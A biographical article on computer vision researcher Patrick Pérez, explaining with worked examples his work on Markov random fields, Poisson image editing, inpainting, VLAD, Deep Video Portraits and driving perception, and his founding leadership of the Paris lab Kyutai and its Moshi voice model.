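# Patrick Pérez: his research career and his leadership of the AI laboratory Kyutai

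## Education and research at Inria and Microsoft, 1990 to 2009

Patrick Pérez is a French researcher in computer vision, the study of how computers can extract information from images and video, or edit them. Since November 2023 he has run Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris that publishes its research openly. Before that, he spent about thirty years doing research in public institutes and companies. His best-known papers on image editing date from the early 2000s, when he worked for Microsoft.

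Pérez received an engineering degree from École Centrale Paris in 1990, specialising in applied mathematics, and a doctorate from the University of Rennes in 1993. After a postdoctoral year in applied mathematics at Brown University in the United States, he joined Inria as a full-time researcher in 1994. These early dates come from a biography on the site of IRISA, the computer science laboratory in Rennes where he prepared his doctorate. A later biography from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics places him at Inria from 1993, which seems to count from the doctorate. He worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, from March 2000 to February 2004. He then returned to Inria as a senior researcher and took charge of its Vista team in Rennes in 2007.

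Inria is France's public research institute for computer science and automatic control. Pérez worked there before and after his time at Microsoft, mostly on finding what moves in a video, measuring how it moves, and dividing the picture into meaningful regions.

### Markov random fields

The brightness of a single pixel is seldom enough to answer any of these questions. A pixel of brightness 80 might belong to a dark object with some noise on it, or to a bright object in shade. A Markov random field is a probability model that also uses the surrounding pixels. Each pixel gets an unknown label, such as the object it belongs to or the direction in which it is moving, and that label depends directly on the labels of only a few neighbours, usually the four or eight pixels around it. Distant pixels influence one another only through the chain of neighbours between them. The idea comes from statistical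 physics. Pérez (1998) recounts in *Markov Random Fields and Images* that a 1984 paper by Geman and Geman brought it to the attention of people working on images.

The model assigns each labelling x of the image an energy U(x), which is a sum of terms that each involve one pixel or a few neighbours. The probability of a labelling is proportional to exp(−U(x)), so labellings with lower energy are more probable. To segment an image, one adds terms that measure how badly each label fits the observed brightness and looks for the labelling with the lowest total energy.

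Invented numbers can illustrate this in the segmentation model that Pérez uses as an example. Suppose dark regions have an average brightness of 50 and bright ones 100, both with a standard deviation of 20. The misfit term is the squared distance from the average, divided by twice the variance. For a pixel of brightness 80, it is 1.125 for "dark" and 0.5 for "bright", so the pixel would be labelled bright if its neighbours were ignored. Now suppose each neighbour with the same label lowers the energy by 0.5. If all four neighbours are dark, the energy for "dark" falls to 1.125 − 2 = −0.875, and the pixel is labelled dark. A pixel of brightness 100 in the same spot would still be labelled bright, with an energy of 0, because its misfit with "dark" is so large that the neighbours only reduce that energy to 3.125 − 2 = 1.125.

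The neighbours' labels are unknown too. An image of 256 by 256 pixels with two possible labels has 2 to the power 65,536 labellings, too many to try. Random search methods find the best one in theory but take impractically long. Quick methods change one pixel at a time and stop when no single change can improve the labelling, which may still be poor.

Pérez worked on this problem for his doctorate, with Fabrice Heitz of Inria. The usual remedy was to solve a shrunken version of the image first, then use the answer as the starting point for the next size up. Researchers generally kept the same model and parameters at every size, with no theory to justify doing so. In 1992, in *Une approche multiéchelle à l'analyse d'images par champs markoviens* (a paper in French on working at several scales), Pérez and Heitz kept the full-size image and its model but restricted the search. Their algorithm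 first considers only labellings that are constant over large square blocks, then over smaller blocks, and finally over single pixels. Because each of these is also a labelling of the full image, its energy can be computed by adding up terms from the original model, and no parameters need retuning. They reported that on real video scenes the algorithm converged faster and reached lower final energies than the usual multiresolution methods, for both detecting and measuring motion.

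The mathematician Basilis Gidas of Brown University had already developed a more rigorous multiscale theory, but Pérez and Heitz judged it far too complex for all but the simplest models. IRISA's *Publications of Patrick Pérez* lists a 1994 conference paper that Pérez wrote with Gidas on segmenting and tracking moving objects.

Two other collaborators from Rennes, Patrick Bouthemy and Étienne Mémin, recur in that list. Bouthemy headed Vista, according to the team's annual report, Inria's *VISTA 2004*. Pérez worked with Mémin, of the University of Rennes 1, on optical flow, the apparent motion of every pixel between one frame and the next. With Thomas Corpetti, they adapted this work to fluids, which stretch and swirl in ways that methods designed for solid objects handle badly. Collet, Thourel and colleagues also applied the label-and-neighbour approach to sonar images at the French naval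 academy in Brest, in *Segmentation markovienne hiérarchique multimodèle d'images sonar haute résolution*, a 1998 paper that Pérez and Bouthemy co-authored.

### Poisson image editing

Pérez kept working with probabilities at Microsoft, but his best-known paper from Cambridge, *Poisson Image Editing* (2003), written with Gangnet and Blake, does not use them. It addresses the visible seam left when an object is cut out of one photograph and pasted into another with different lighting and colour. Blurring the seam hides it only partly. The three proposed copying the differences between neighbouring pixels and letting the pixel values change. This was partly because people notice abrupt local changes, such as edges and texture, but barely notice a gradual change in brightness across a region.

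The user draws a rough outline around the object in the source picture and chooses where it should go in the target. The program records the source's gradients, the changes in value from each pixel to the next, and discards the pixel values themselves. It fixes the border of the patch to the target picture's existing values, then finds the pixel values inside whose gradients differ from the recorded ones by the smallest sum of squared errors.

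A row of five pixels is enough to show the effect. The two end pixels are the border, where the target's values are 10 and 18.

| | Border | Inside | Inside | Inside | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source values | 50 | 53 | 55 | 54 | 54 |
| Plain paste into the target | 10 | 53 | 55 | 54 | 18 |
| Poisson paste into the target | 10 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 18 |

Plain pasting produces a seam, with a jump of 43 at the left and a drop of 36 at the right. The source's four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 0, a total rise of 4, but the target has to rise by 8 between its two borders. The steps must therefore add up to 4 more. Adding all 4 to one step would give a squared error of 4² = 16, while adding 1 to each step gives a total squared error of only 4. The steps become 4, 3, 0 and 1, and the row reads 10, 14, 17, 17, 18. This removes the seam and keeps the source's small bump as a levelling-off.

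In two dimensions, the method minimises ∬|∇f − v|² over the patch, where f is the unknown image, ∇f its gradient and v the gradient field taken from the source, with f held to the target's values on the border. By the calculus of variations, the solution satisfies the Poisson equation, Δf = div v, which gives the method its name. Δ is the Laplacian, which on a pixel grid compares a pixel with its neighbours. If v is the gradient of a source image g, the equation becomes Δf = Δg, so four times each pixel minus the sum of its four neighbours must be the same as in the source. In the single row above, the equivalent is twice the pixel minus its two neighbours, and 2×14 − 10 − 17 and 2×53 − 50 − 55 both equal 1. Once the border is fixed, the equation has exactly one solution. The correction added to the source then equals the difference between target and source on the border and interpolates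 it smoothly across the patch.

The method was practical on computers of the time. Pérez and colleagues solved the system for a disc of 60,000 pixels in 0.4 seconds on a Pentium 4, and a colour picture needs one system for each of its three channels. Because the border blends automatically, the user no longer has to trace the object's outline exactly, which had been the tedious part.

Changing v gives the same method other uses. Keeping the stronger of the source and target gradients at each point lets an editor place a rainbow over a landscape, or handwriting over a textured wall, without erasing the background. Keeping only the gradients at strong edges flattens fine texture. Other choices brighten an underexposed object or make a rectangular image repeat without visible seams.

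The pasted object takes on the brightness of its new surroundings, even when the user doesn't want it to. In the table, a patch with values around 54 ended up around 17. Where the outline touches another object in the target, that object's colour bleeds into the patch. Pérez and colleagues showed this defect themselves and offered the mixed gradients as a way to limit it.

*Poisson Image Editing* (2003) had precedents. In 2002, Fattal and co-workers had rebuilt whole images from altered gradients, and Adobe had added a Healing Brush to Photoshop that also pasted without seams, using a method it had not published. A review of the same title by Di Martino, Facciolo and Meinhardt-Llopis (2016) credits the 2003 paper with being first to state the problem as a minimisation and to set out the most common applications, which seems fair.

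### Filling holes by copying patches

Removing an object is harder in one respect than adding one, because no source picture supplies gradients for the hole it leaves. Without them, the Poisson method only fills the hole with a blur. Researchers had two methods for filling such holes. "Inpainting" extended lines inward from the edge by a process like the diffusion of heat, which worked for scratches but blurred anything larger. "Texture synthesis" copied small samples of textures such as grass or brick, but tended to break lines. Criminisi, Pérez and Toyama (2004), in *Region Filling and Object Removal by Exemplar-Based Image Inpainting*, argued that copying can handle both lines and texture if the hole is filled in the right order.

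Their algorithm places a small square patch, 9 by 9 pixels by default, on every point along the edge of the hole and computes a priority for each:

P(p) = C(p) × D(p)

C, the confidence term, is the average confidence of the pixels in the patch. Pixels of the original photograph start with confidence 1 and pixels in the hole with 0. On the first row of a straight-sided hole, four of the patch's nine rows are known, so C is 36/81, or about 0.44. D, the data term, measures how strongly a line in the image runs into the hole at that point. It is largest where a sharp edge meets the boundary at a right angle. The algorithm takes the patch with the highest priority and searches the rest of the photograph for the square that best matches its known pixels, by the sum of squared differences. It then copies the missing pixels from that square and gives them the patch's confidence, 0.44 in this case,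 so confidence falls towards the middle of the hole. The algorithm recalculates the priorities and repeats these steps until the hole is full.

The filling order matters because the algorithm uses each copied pixel to find the next match. Until then, the default had been to fill a hole from its edge inward, ring by ring. If the hole straddles the horizon at sea, this method extends sky and water inward at the same speed, and they meet wherever the shape of the hole brings them together, so the horizon comes out bent. With the data term, the algorithm extends the horizon across the hole first, then fills in sky and water on either side. With the data term alone, some lines would shoot across the hole and keep growing, but falling confidence limits their growth.

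Criminisi and colleagues demonstrated the method by removing an entire bungee jumper, 12% of the picture, from a photograph in which earlier researchers had removed only the cord. It continued the shoreline and the edge of a roof across the gap in 18 seconds. An earlier patch-copying program took about ten minutes, and diffusion left a blur without texture. The timings are reliable, but the judgements of quality rest on looking at the pictures, as was normal then. In one test the method joined the straight sides of a triangle correctly but left the circles slightly misshapen, and Criminisi and colleagues conceded that a rival method by Jia and co-workers was clearly better at connecting curved structures. More fundamentally, the program can only copy what the rest of the photograph contains.

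### What became of the two methods

Both ideas spread quickly. Di Martino and colleagues list uses of gradient editing for stitching overlapping photographs together, for cutting out objects with furry or wispy outlines, and for video. They also describe a method by Shen and co-workers that combines both Cambridge techniques by copying patches to fill a hole in the gradients, then solving the Poisson equation to recover the picture. Other researchers worked on the known faults. Tao and co-workers, for instance, reduced colour bleeding by moving the leftover error into heavily textured areas, where it is least visible.

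Poisson editing has lasted well, perhaps because it is a short piece of mathematics with a single purpose. The blogger geeksilas notes in *Poisson Blending vs Copy–Paste* that OpenCV, a free software library for computer vision, includes a mode related to the gradient mixing of 2003. For filling large holes, neural networks have mostly replaced patch copying. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on data. One trained on many pictures can fill a gap with things that appear nowhere in the photograph being edited. Pérez contributed to this change. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Patrick Pérez*, lists a 2020 paper with Arnaud Dapogny and Matthieu Cord on completing images with a neural network.

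### Tracking, and the return to Rennes

At Microsoft, Pérez's probabilistic work was mainly on tracking, which means following a chosen person or object through a video. Earlier colour-based trackers searched each frame for the one window whose colours best matched a reference, and could lose the target when something of similar colour passed behind it. In *Color-Based Probabilistic Tracking*, Pérez, Hue and colleagues (2002) instead used a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the object's position, weights each by how well the colours there match, drops the poor ones, and moves the rest forward to the next frame. Because it keeps several guesses, the tracker can recover after the object has disappeared completely for a few frames. Pérez, Vermaak and Blake (2004) later combined colour with motion and sound.

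In December 2003, shortly before leaving Microsoft, Pérez obtained his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research, at Rennes. Back at Inria, he worked increasingly on recognising human actions in video. He and Ivan Laptev published work in 2007 on finding particular actions in films, and in 2008 and 2009 they published work with others on recognising actions from any camera viewpoint. Pérez led Vista for about two years. In November 2009 he left for the technology company Thomson's corporate research laboratory in Cesson-Sévigné, on the edge of Rennes.

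## Industrial research at Technicolor and Valeo, 2009 to 2023

Thomson soon took the name Technicolor, and Pérez worked there until 2018. A biography from the Teratec forum gives his title as distinguished scientist. The company served the film and television industry, which had obvious uses for much of his earlier research. His own list of journal articles includes papers with Alasdair Newson and others on filling holes in video and detecting line scratches in old films. He also worked again with Patrick Bouthemy of Rennes, on rotoscoping, which is tracing an object's outline through every frame of a shot.

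During these years, Pérez and Rémi Gribonval of Inria studied how to compress data before learning from it, for instance by reducing a large training set to a short numerical summary and fitting a statistical model to the summary alone. Pérez also worked with Christian Theobalt of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics on reconstructing faces in three dimensions from ordinary video.

### VLAD, a compact description of a picture

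To find other photographs of the same building in a collection of millions, a program usually starts from local descriptors. It picks out distinctive spots in a picture and describes the pattern around each with a list of numbers, 128 of them in the common SIFT format. Storing and comparing all these lists for millions of pictures takes too much memory and time. The standard summary of a picture's descriptors, called a bag of words, used a fixed set of reference points, which were typical descriptors learned from other pictures. The program assigned each descriptor to its nearest reference point and kept only the count for each point. This worked, but it needed many thousands of reference points.

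Jégou, Douze and colleagues (2010), in *Aggregating Local Descriptors into a Compact Image Representation*, proposed keeping more information about each reference point and using far fewer of them. Pérez was one of the four authors, with Matthijs Douze, Cordelia Schmid and Hervé Jégou, later a founding member of Kyutai. Their method, VLAD (vector of locally aggregated descriptors), also assigns each descriptor x to its nearest reference point μ, but then adds up the differences:

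v = Σ (x − μ)

If descriptors had only two numbers, a reference point might be at (2,1). If the program assigns it the descriptors (3,1) and (2,3), the differences are (1,0) and (0,2), which add up to (1,2). A bag of words would record only that there were two descriptors. VLAD also records their direction from the reference point, although opposite differences cancel out, so (3,1) and (1,1) would give (0,0).

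The program joins the sums for all reference points into one long vector. With 16 reference points and SIFT descriptors, the vector has 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, which the program compresses in two steps. It first projects the vector onto the few directions in which pictures differ most. Then it cuts the shorter vector into, say, 16 pieces and replaces each with the most similar of 256 stored pieces. One byte is enough to identify a stored piece, so the whole picture takes 16 bytes. Keeping more directions reduces the error from the first step but increases the error from the second, so the four researchers chose the number that minimised the total.

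The 2010 paper reported that 20 bytes per image gave accuracy comparable to a bag of words, and that searching 10 million images took about 50 milliseconds. Pérez also co-authored a longer study, *Aggregating local image descriptors into compact codes* (Jégou, Perronnin and colleagues, 2012). It compared VLAD with the Fisher vector, which shares each descriptor among several reference points according to probabilities. VLAD is a simplified limiting case of the Fisher vector. The table gives some of the results on two test collections. For the holiday photographs, a score of 100 would mean that every correct picture ranked ahead of every wrong one. The Kentucky collection has four pictures of each object, and the score is the average number of them among the first four results.

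| Method | Bytes per image | Holiday photographs (out of 100) | Kentucky objects (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, 20,000 reference points | 10,364 | 43.7 | 2.87 |
| Bag of words, 200,000 reference points | 12,886 | 54.0 | 2.81 |
| VLAD, 16 reference points | 16 | 46.0 | 2.88 |
| VLAD, 64 reference points | 40 | 49.5 | 3.10 |
| Fisher vector, 64 reference points | 16 | 50.6 | 3.10 |
| Fisher vector, 256 reference points | 320 | 63.4 | 3.47 |

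With 16 bytes per image, VLAD scored slightly higher than the smaller bag of words while using about 650 times less memory. The larger bag of words scored eight points higher than VLAD on the holiday photographs, and it also did better on pictures of Oxford buildings, where the objects resemble one another and a large set of reference points helps. For the largest test, Jégou and colleagues used the Fisher vector at 68 bytes per image and searched 100 million images in about 245 milliseconds on a single processor core. At 20 bytes each, a billion images would fit in 20 gigabytes of memory.

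Neural networks have since replaced SIFT in most image search, but VLAD's way of summing differences is still used. NetVLAD, a 2016 method by other researchers, made it a layer of a neural network so that training could adjust the reference points as well. In *SuperPlace*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that NetVLAD still competed with newer methods at recognising places from photographs. Their version, which applies NetVLAD to the output of a general-purpose vision network and adds a compression layer, came first on a public leaderboard for street scenes. *HyperLoop* (2026) still uses the original combination of VLAD and SIFT, with only eight reference points, to help planetary exploration robots recognise ground they have already mapped.

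### Deep Video Portraits

The best-known result of the work with Theobalt, *Deep Video Portraits* (Kim, Garrido and colleagues, 2018), came out just after Pérez had left Technicolor. Its method transferred one person's head pose, facial expression, gaze and blinking to an existing video of another person. Earlier systems could change the expression but left the head moving as it had in the original video. The paper's ten authors included Pérez, Theobalt and Pablo Garrido of Technicolor, who had worked with the other two on face reconstruction and dubbing since at least 2014.

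The system fits a three-dimensional face model to every frame of both videos. The model describes a face with 261 numbers: 160 for its shape and skin, 64 for the expression, 27 for the lighting, 6 for the position and rotation of the head, and 4 for the direction of the eyes. The system keeps the target's shape, skin and lighting and takes the rest from the source. It then draws a crude computer-graphics face from the combined numbers. Finally, a neural network turns a short sequence of these drawings into a realistic frame, adding the hair, body and background, which the face model doesn't cover.

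That network learns from real footage of the target to reproduce each frame from a crude drawing of it. A second network, the discriminator, learns at the same time to distinguish real frames from generated ones, and its output is used to make the first network's frames more realistic. The method needs a separate network for each person and scene. A few minutes of video were enough, but training took 10 hours at a resolution of only 256 by 256 pixels.

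Kim and colleagues showed five-second clips to 204 people in two online studies and asked whether each clip looked real. Viewers rated 47% of the generated clips and 80% of the real ones as real. *Deep Video Portraits* concludes that the results "already fool about 60% of the participants", though that figure seems to come from dividing 47 by 80. For dubbing, which requires matching the lips to speech in another language, viewers rated 51% of the new clips as real, against 21% for the method that Garrido, Pérez, Theobalt and others had published in 2015. A rival system that generated videos of Barack Obama from speech alone scored higher on realism, 64% to 50%, but it had trained on 17 hours of video, against 1.3 minutes for *Deep Video Portraits* in that comparison. The *Deep Video Portraits* method produced visible errors with large head turns and unusual expressions.

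The paper mentions misuse only in a sentence near the end, which calls for ways to verify that a video is authentic, such as invisible watermarks. In a much longer statement on the project's web page, the team acknowledged that people could alter videos maliciously, urged viewers to be more critical of video without proof of origin, and proposed that companies selling such software watermark every edited video. The team had also trained networks to detect its own forgeries. It had no plans to release the software, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics press release *AI could make dodgy lip sync dubbing a thing of the past* (2018).

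Withholding the software was a precaution, but some of the team's reassurance looks weak. On the web page, the team described most forgeries as easy to spot, but in the paper's abstract it called the edits "hard to detect". The team also argued that an accurate detector can always be trained for any specific forgery method. Even if so, someone has to know which method to train for, and a forger has no reason to disclose it or to add a watermark. The problem became more pressing when later systems no longer needed hours of training for each new face. In 2020, Pérez and Theobalt themselves published two methods for controlling the pose and expression of a face in a single portrait image.

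### valeo.ai

Valeo, a French maker of car parts, founded the research centre valeo.ai in Paris in June 2017. In January 2018, Valeo described it as the first global research centre for artificial intelligence and deep learning in cars, and named Pérez its scientific director. He started in March. His job was to build links with universities and start-ups, and to make sure the researchers worked closely with Valeo's engineering centres. A scientific committee, including the mathematician Stéphane Mallat of the Collège de France, was to advise him. Valeo also announced partnerships with Inria, Télécom ParisTech, Mines ParisTech and the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission.

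Pérez later also became Valeo's vice-president for AI. In September 2023, shortly before he left, valeo.ai's team page listed 25 researchers including him, seven of them doctoral students shared with universities. The group was small for a multinational company, but it had academic partners in Paris, Lyon, Vannes, Lausanne and Prague, including Gribonval, who was by then in Lyon. Matthieu Cord, a professor at Sorbonne University who also worked at valeo.ai, became Pérez's most regular co-author of the period. Gilles Puy, who had published with Pérez at Technicolor, also joined the group.

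The team worked on combining data from cameras, radar and laser scanners, on training with less human labelling, and on what it called dependable models. A dependable model should keep working when the weather turns bad or something blocks a sensor, or at least detect the problem so that another system or a person can take over. This matters to car companies because a driver may have no chance to correct an error, whereas people using Pérez's earlier photo-editing methods could undo a bad result.

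### Training on simulated streets

A camera system for driving typically has to label every pixel of an image as road, pedestrian, car and so on, a task known as semantic segmentation. To train a network for this task, people have to label thousands of pictures pixel by pixel. Video games are a cheaper source of labeled pictures, because the software that draws a street already has the data to label every pixel. But a network trained on game images performs much worse on real ones. Domain adaptation is meant to close this gap, in this case by adding unlabeled real pictures to the training.

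Vu, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *ADVENT*, started from the observation that a network trained on simulated streets gives confident answers for simulated images and hesitant ones for real images. Tuan-Hung Vu led the work at valeo.ai, with Himalaya Jain, Maxime Bucher, Cord and Pérez. They measured hesitation by entropy. For a pixel to which the network gives probabilities P₁ to P_C over C classes, the entropy is

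E = −(1/log C) Σ P log P

which runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1, while 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.47.

Their simpler method trains the network to label simulated images correctly while keeping its entropy low on real ones. This makes its answers more confident but not necessarily right, since the network could confidently label everything as road. The team found that the method could favour easy classes, so they sometimes added a penalty when a class became much rarer in the network's answers than in the simulated data.

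The other method uses a discriminator, as *Deep Video Portraits* does. The discriminator receives a map of the network's uncertainty about each class at each pixel, and learns to classify whether the map came from a simulated or a real image. Training then adjusts the segmentation network until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two. The simpler method treats every pixel separately, but the discriminator processes the whole map, so this method can also use the similar layouts of real and simulated streets, with the road low in the picture and the sky at the top.

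Vu and colleagues trained their model on either 24,966 labelled frames from the game Grand Theft Auto V or 9,400 labelled images from SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated streets. They added 2,975 unlabelled photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes, and tested on 500 others. With either source of labelled images, their method outperformed the best then published, with cleaner edges around objects and fewer large areas of confusion. They released their code. The 2019 CVPR conference, one of the main meetings in computer vision, selected the paper for an oral presentation.

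Still, the method needed pictures of the real conditions in advance, and a carmaker cannot photograph every kind of weather in every city. Later work by the group reduced this need. dblp lists a 2020 paper that combined cameras with three-dimensional data, and a 2023 paper by Mohammad Fahes, Vu, Pérez and others that replaced the pictures with a written description of the new conditions. Fahes and Pérez were still publishing together in 2026.

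### Predicting and explaining failures

Even a well-adapted network makes some mistakes, so a car needs a way to detect when its network's predictions are unreliable. The usual measure of confidence is the highest probability the network gives to any class. Suppose it gives an object a probability of 0.6 for car, 0.3 for pedestrian and 0.1 for cyclist, and the object is a pedestrian. The highest probability, 0.6, suggests fairly high confidence even though the prediction is wrong. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Charles Corbière, Nicolas Thome, Avner Bar-Hen, Cord and Pérez proposed using the probability given to the correct class instead, which is 0.3 here.

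The true-class probability can determine whether the model's answer is right. With three classes, the answer must be wrong if this probability is below a third, because at least one class must score a third or more. It must be right if the probability is above a half, because no other class can then score as high. Between a third and a half, the answer may be right or wrong.

The correct class is not available on the road, so the team trained a second, smaller network, ConfidNet, to estimate the true-class probability from the features that the first network extracts from the image. They left the first network unchanged, ran it on labelled pictures, and penalised ConfidNet by the squared difference between its estimate and the actual value. If ConfidNet estimated 0.4 for the pedestrian, the penalty would be (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. In use, the system would treat any answer whose estimate fell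 below a set threshold as a likely failure.

The researchers also tried training the second network on whether each answer was right or wrong, but the true-class probability worked better. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) suggests that the probability carries more information. A pedestrian given a probability of 0.3 and one given 0.01 both count as errors under a right-or-wrong label, though the network came much closer to the correct answer for the first. The difference matters most when there are few errors to learn from, which is normal for a good classifier. Making ConfidNet deeper did not improve it, according to the follow-up paper, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), which Vu and Antoine Saporta co-authored.

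ConfidNet is itself a neural network with limited training data, so unusual conditions could mislead both it and the network it monitors. It also chooses among known classes, such as car, pedestrian and cyclist, none of which fits a sofa lying on a motorway. Other researchers at valeo.ai addressed this problem with ObsNet. In September 2022, it ranked first on a public test of detecting unfamiliar objects, among methods that had not been trained on examples of them.

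In 2022, Éloi Zablocki, Hédi Ben-Younes, Pérez and Cord published a review of methods for explaining camera-based driving systems and the problems that remained. Such methods can help engineers find out why a system failed. The same group also worked on counterfactual explanations, which are slightly altered images that would have changed the system's decision. If removing a distant red light from the picture makes the system drive on, the light probably made it stop.

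Pérez left Valeo in 2023, and Cord succeeded him as scientific director. The laboratory has continued to publish, and its selected publications include seven papers in the main programme of CVPR 2026.

### Editorial posts, honours and citations

Pérez served as an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* and on the editorial board of the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, two leading computer vision journals. An IRISA biography from about the time he joined Thomson lists both posts. In 2023 he was also one of the industry relations chairs of ICCV, a major computer vision conference held in Paris that year.

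Few honours for Pérez are on record, and the biographies from IRISA, Valeo and the Teratec forum mention no paper prize or fellowship. Neither does his own list of articles. He may have received some that these sources omit, but the evidence for his standing is mainly the posts he held and how others used his work.

His output is easier to document, though the counts disagree. In January 2018, Valeo credited him with nearly 300 publications and about 30 patents. The dblp record lists 65 journal articles and 199 conference papers up to 2025, including at least one, on database storage, that is probably by someone else with the same name. Rankless, a site that uses OpenAlex data, lists 5,900 citations but only 110 papers, fewer than half as many as dblp, so his true citation count is probably much higher.

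## Founding and leading Kyutai, 2023 to 2026

Kyutai opened on 17 November 2023 with an event at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. Its donors were Xavier Niel, whose Iliad group owns the telecom operator Free; Rodolphe Saadé, who heads the shipping company CMA CGM; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Kyutai's name means "sphere" in Japanese. In a post that day, the laboratory promised to share the models, code and technical details of every project, and said the first would be about voice.

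Pérez was chief executive from the start and one of six founding researchers. Kyutai (2023) introduced the other five in its launch press release:

| Researcher | Had worked at | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandre Défossez | Facebook AI Research | Audio compression (EnCodec) and music generation (MusicGen) |
| Edouard Grave | Apple, Facebook AI Research | Co-led development of the language model LLaMA |
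| Hervé Jégou | Inria, Facebook AI Research | Search in very large image collections; the Faiss search library |
| Laurent Mazaré | Goldman Sachs, Jane Street, DeepMind | Trading models; machine-learning libraries for the programming language Rust |
| Neil Zeghidour | Facebook AI Research, Google DeepMind | The first audio codec made entirely of neural networks |

Pérez and Jégou had already worked together on VLAD, a compact image description. Kyutai's scientific committee consisted of Yejin Choi of the University of Washington, who studies how large models differ from human intelligence; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen.

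### Money and legal form

The press release listed nearly €300 million as "already invested". Iliad and CMA CGM had each given €100 million, but the release did not specify Schmidt's share. The city of Paris questioned Pérez on 19 September 2024 during a series of hearings on AI. In the transcript, *La recherche sur l'IA a Paris* (Ville de Paris, 2024), he gives nearly €300 million as the official figure and adds that the real one is lower. Since the two French groups gave €200 million in total, Schmidt and any smaller donors must have given less than €100 million between them.

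Pérez also told the hearing that the two French groups had no plans to give more. Kyutai had enough money for some years, but it would run out sooner if the lab greatly expanded its computing power, and he had begun looking for other donors. Later press reports describe the €300 million as a promise to invest by 2027, which is hard to reconcile with a press release that said the money had already been invested.

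Kyutai began as a "fonds de dotation" (endowment fund), a type of French non-profit financed by donations. In 2024 Pérez was preparing to turn it into a "fondation reconnue d'utilité publique", a foundation that the state recognises as serving the public interest. Being a non-profit made hiring harder, because Kyutai had no shares to offer people whom Google and Facebook were also trying to recruit.

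The team grew slowly from eight permanent members at the time of the hearing. In December 2024, *Kyutai, le commando français contre l'IA américaine* (Filloux, 2024) reported about twenty employees in one wing of a seventeenth-century mansion in the Marais. Défossez gave a figure of 22 in June 2026, including postdocs and interns, while press reports that September put the number of researchers at about thirty.

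### Pérez's role

At the hearing, Pérez described himself as the only one of the six founders who no longer programmed. Much of the work he described was meant to leave the others undisturbed. He looked for donors, negotiated with media companies over access to recordings, and declined or postponed most offers of partnership. Kyutai had no development partners at that point, and he described even Scaleway, the Iliad subsidiary that provided its computers, as a supplier. He is also an author of several Kyutai papers, though little is publicly known about what he contributed to each.

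The Paris transcript of September 2024 and an undated speaker page on Artefact's Adopt AI site both list Pérez as Kyutai's chief executive. It is unconfirmed who holds the post in late 2026.

### Moshi

Kyutai first demonstrated its voice model, Moshi, in Paris on 3 July 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that it could speak in 70 emotions and styles, and that it recited a poem of its own in a thick French accent. OpenAI had promised a similar product but delayed it over safety concerns. Kyutai put a demonstration online in July and released the model and its code on 18 September, the day before the Paris hearing.

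Voice assistants had until then used a chain of separate programs to detect speech, transcribe it, write an answer with a language model and read the answer out. In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) found this design unsuited to real conversation. The delays added up to several seconds, whereas people reply after about 230 milliseconds on average. The transcript lost tone of voice and background sounds. The programs also assumed that speakers take turns, although people talk over one another for 10 to 20% of their speaking time. The six founders wrote the paper with Manu Orsini and Amélie Royer.

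Moshi is a full-duplex speech model: it listens and speaks at the same time, so either side can interrupt. Kyutai built it on Helium, its own text model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public English text. For such a model to work with sound, the team first had to turn the sound into a short series of numbers.

A second network, Mimi, does this. It is a codec, a program that compresses and reconstructs sound. Mimi cuts speech into 80-millisecond frames and describes each with eight codes. A code is the position of an entry in a fixed list of patterns. Mimi picks a pattern close to the frame, then uses later lists to describe the remaining error.

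For example, suppose a frame were the single number 73 and the first list held 0, 50 and 100. The closest entry is 50, which leaves 23. If the second list holds −20, 0 and 20, the closest entry to 23 is 20, which leaves 3. If the third list holds −4, 0 and 4, the closest entry to 3 is 4, which brings the total to 74, an error of 1. The three lists store nine numbers and allow 27 combinations.

Mimi's lists have 2,048 entries each, so a code takes 11 bits. At 12.5 frames a second, that makes

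12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second

This agrees with the 1.1 kilobits per second given in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models. One channel of a compact disc takes about 700 kilobits per second. The team also used another speech model to train Mimi so that its first code carries information about the words being spoken. Without such information, models that generate sound tend to produce unintelligible speech.

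At every step Moshi handles 17 items: eight codes for the user's voice, eight for its own, and one piece of text for its own words. Because each voice has a separate stream, the two can overlap, and no program has to decide where a turn ends. *RetroThinker* (2026), a later paper on speech models, describes how Moshi splits the work between two networks. A large one, which starts from Helium, takes in all the streams and predicts the next piece of text. A smaller one then predicts the eight codes for Moshi's voice. The large network therefore runs 12.5 times a second, rather than the more than 200 it would need to go through all 17 items in sequence.

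Kyutai calls the text stream "Inner Monologue". Models trained only on sound pick up grammar and vocabulary but few facts. Moshi predicts each word just before its sound, which lets it use what Helium learned from text. Some earlier models wrote out the whole answer before speaking, which is too slow for live conversation. Moshi writes the text frame by frame as it speaks, and most frames need no new text because people say only two or three words a second.

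The resulting delay is 160 milliseconds in theory, the length of two frames, and about 200 milliseconds in practice on an Nvidia L4 processor. Both are shorter than the average pause in human conversation.

Recordings with each speaker on a separate track are scarce, so Kyutai's small team trained Moshi in stages. They started with ordinary audio, then simulated separate tracks using software that detects who is speaking. Moshi next learned to handle interruptions and overlaps from Fisher, a collection of telephone conversations. For the last stage, Kyutai generated 20,000 hours of artificial dialogue between Moshi and a user. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues report in *moshika pytorch bf16*, the page that accompanies one version of the model, that they used 1,016 Nvidia H100 processors, all from Scaleway.

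### How well Moshi worked

Défossez and colleagues reported that Moshi outperformed earlier models combining speech and text at modelling speech and answering spoken questions. It could also use up to five minutes of earlier conversation. In their experiments, predicting text first made the speech much better and kept it coherent for longer. They also tested sound quality and intelligibility, and analysed the system's safety.

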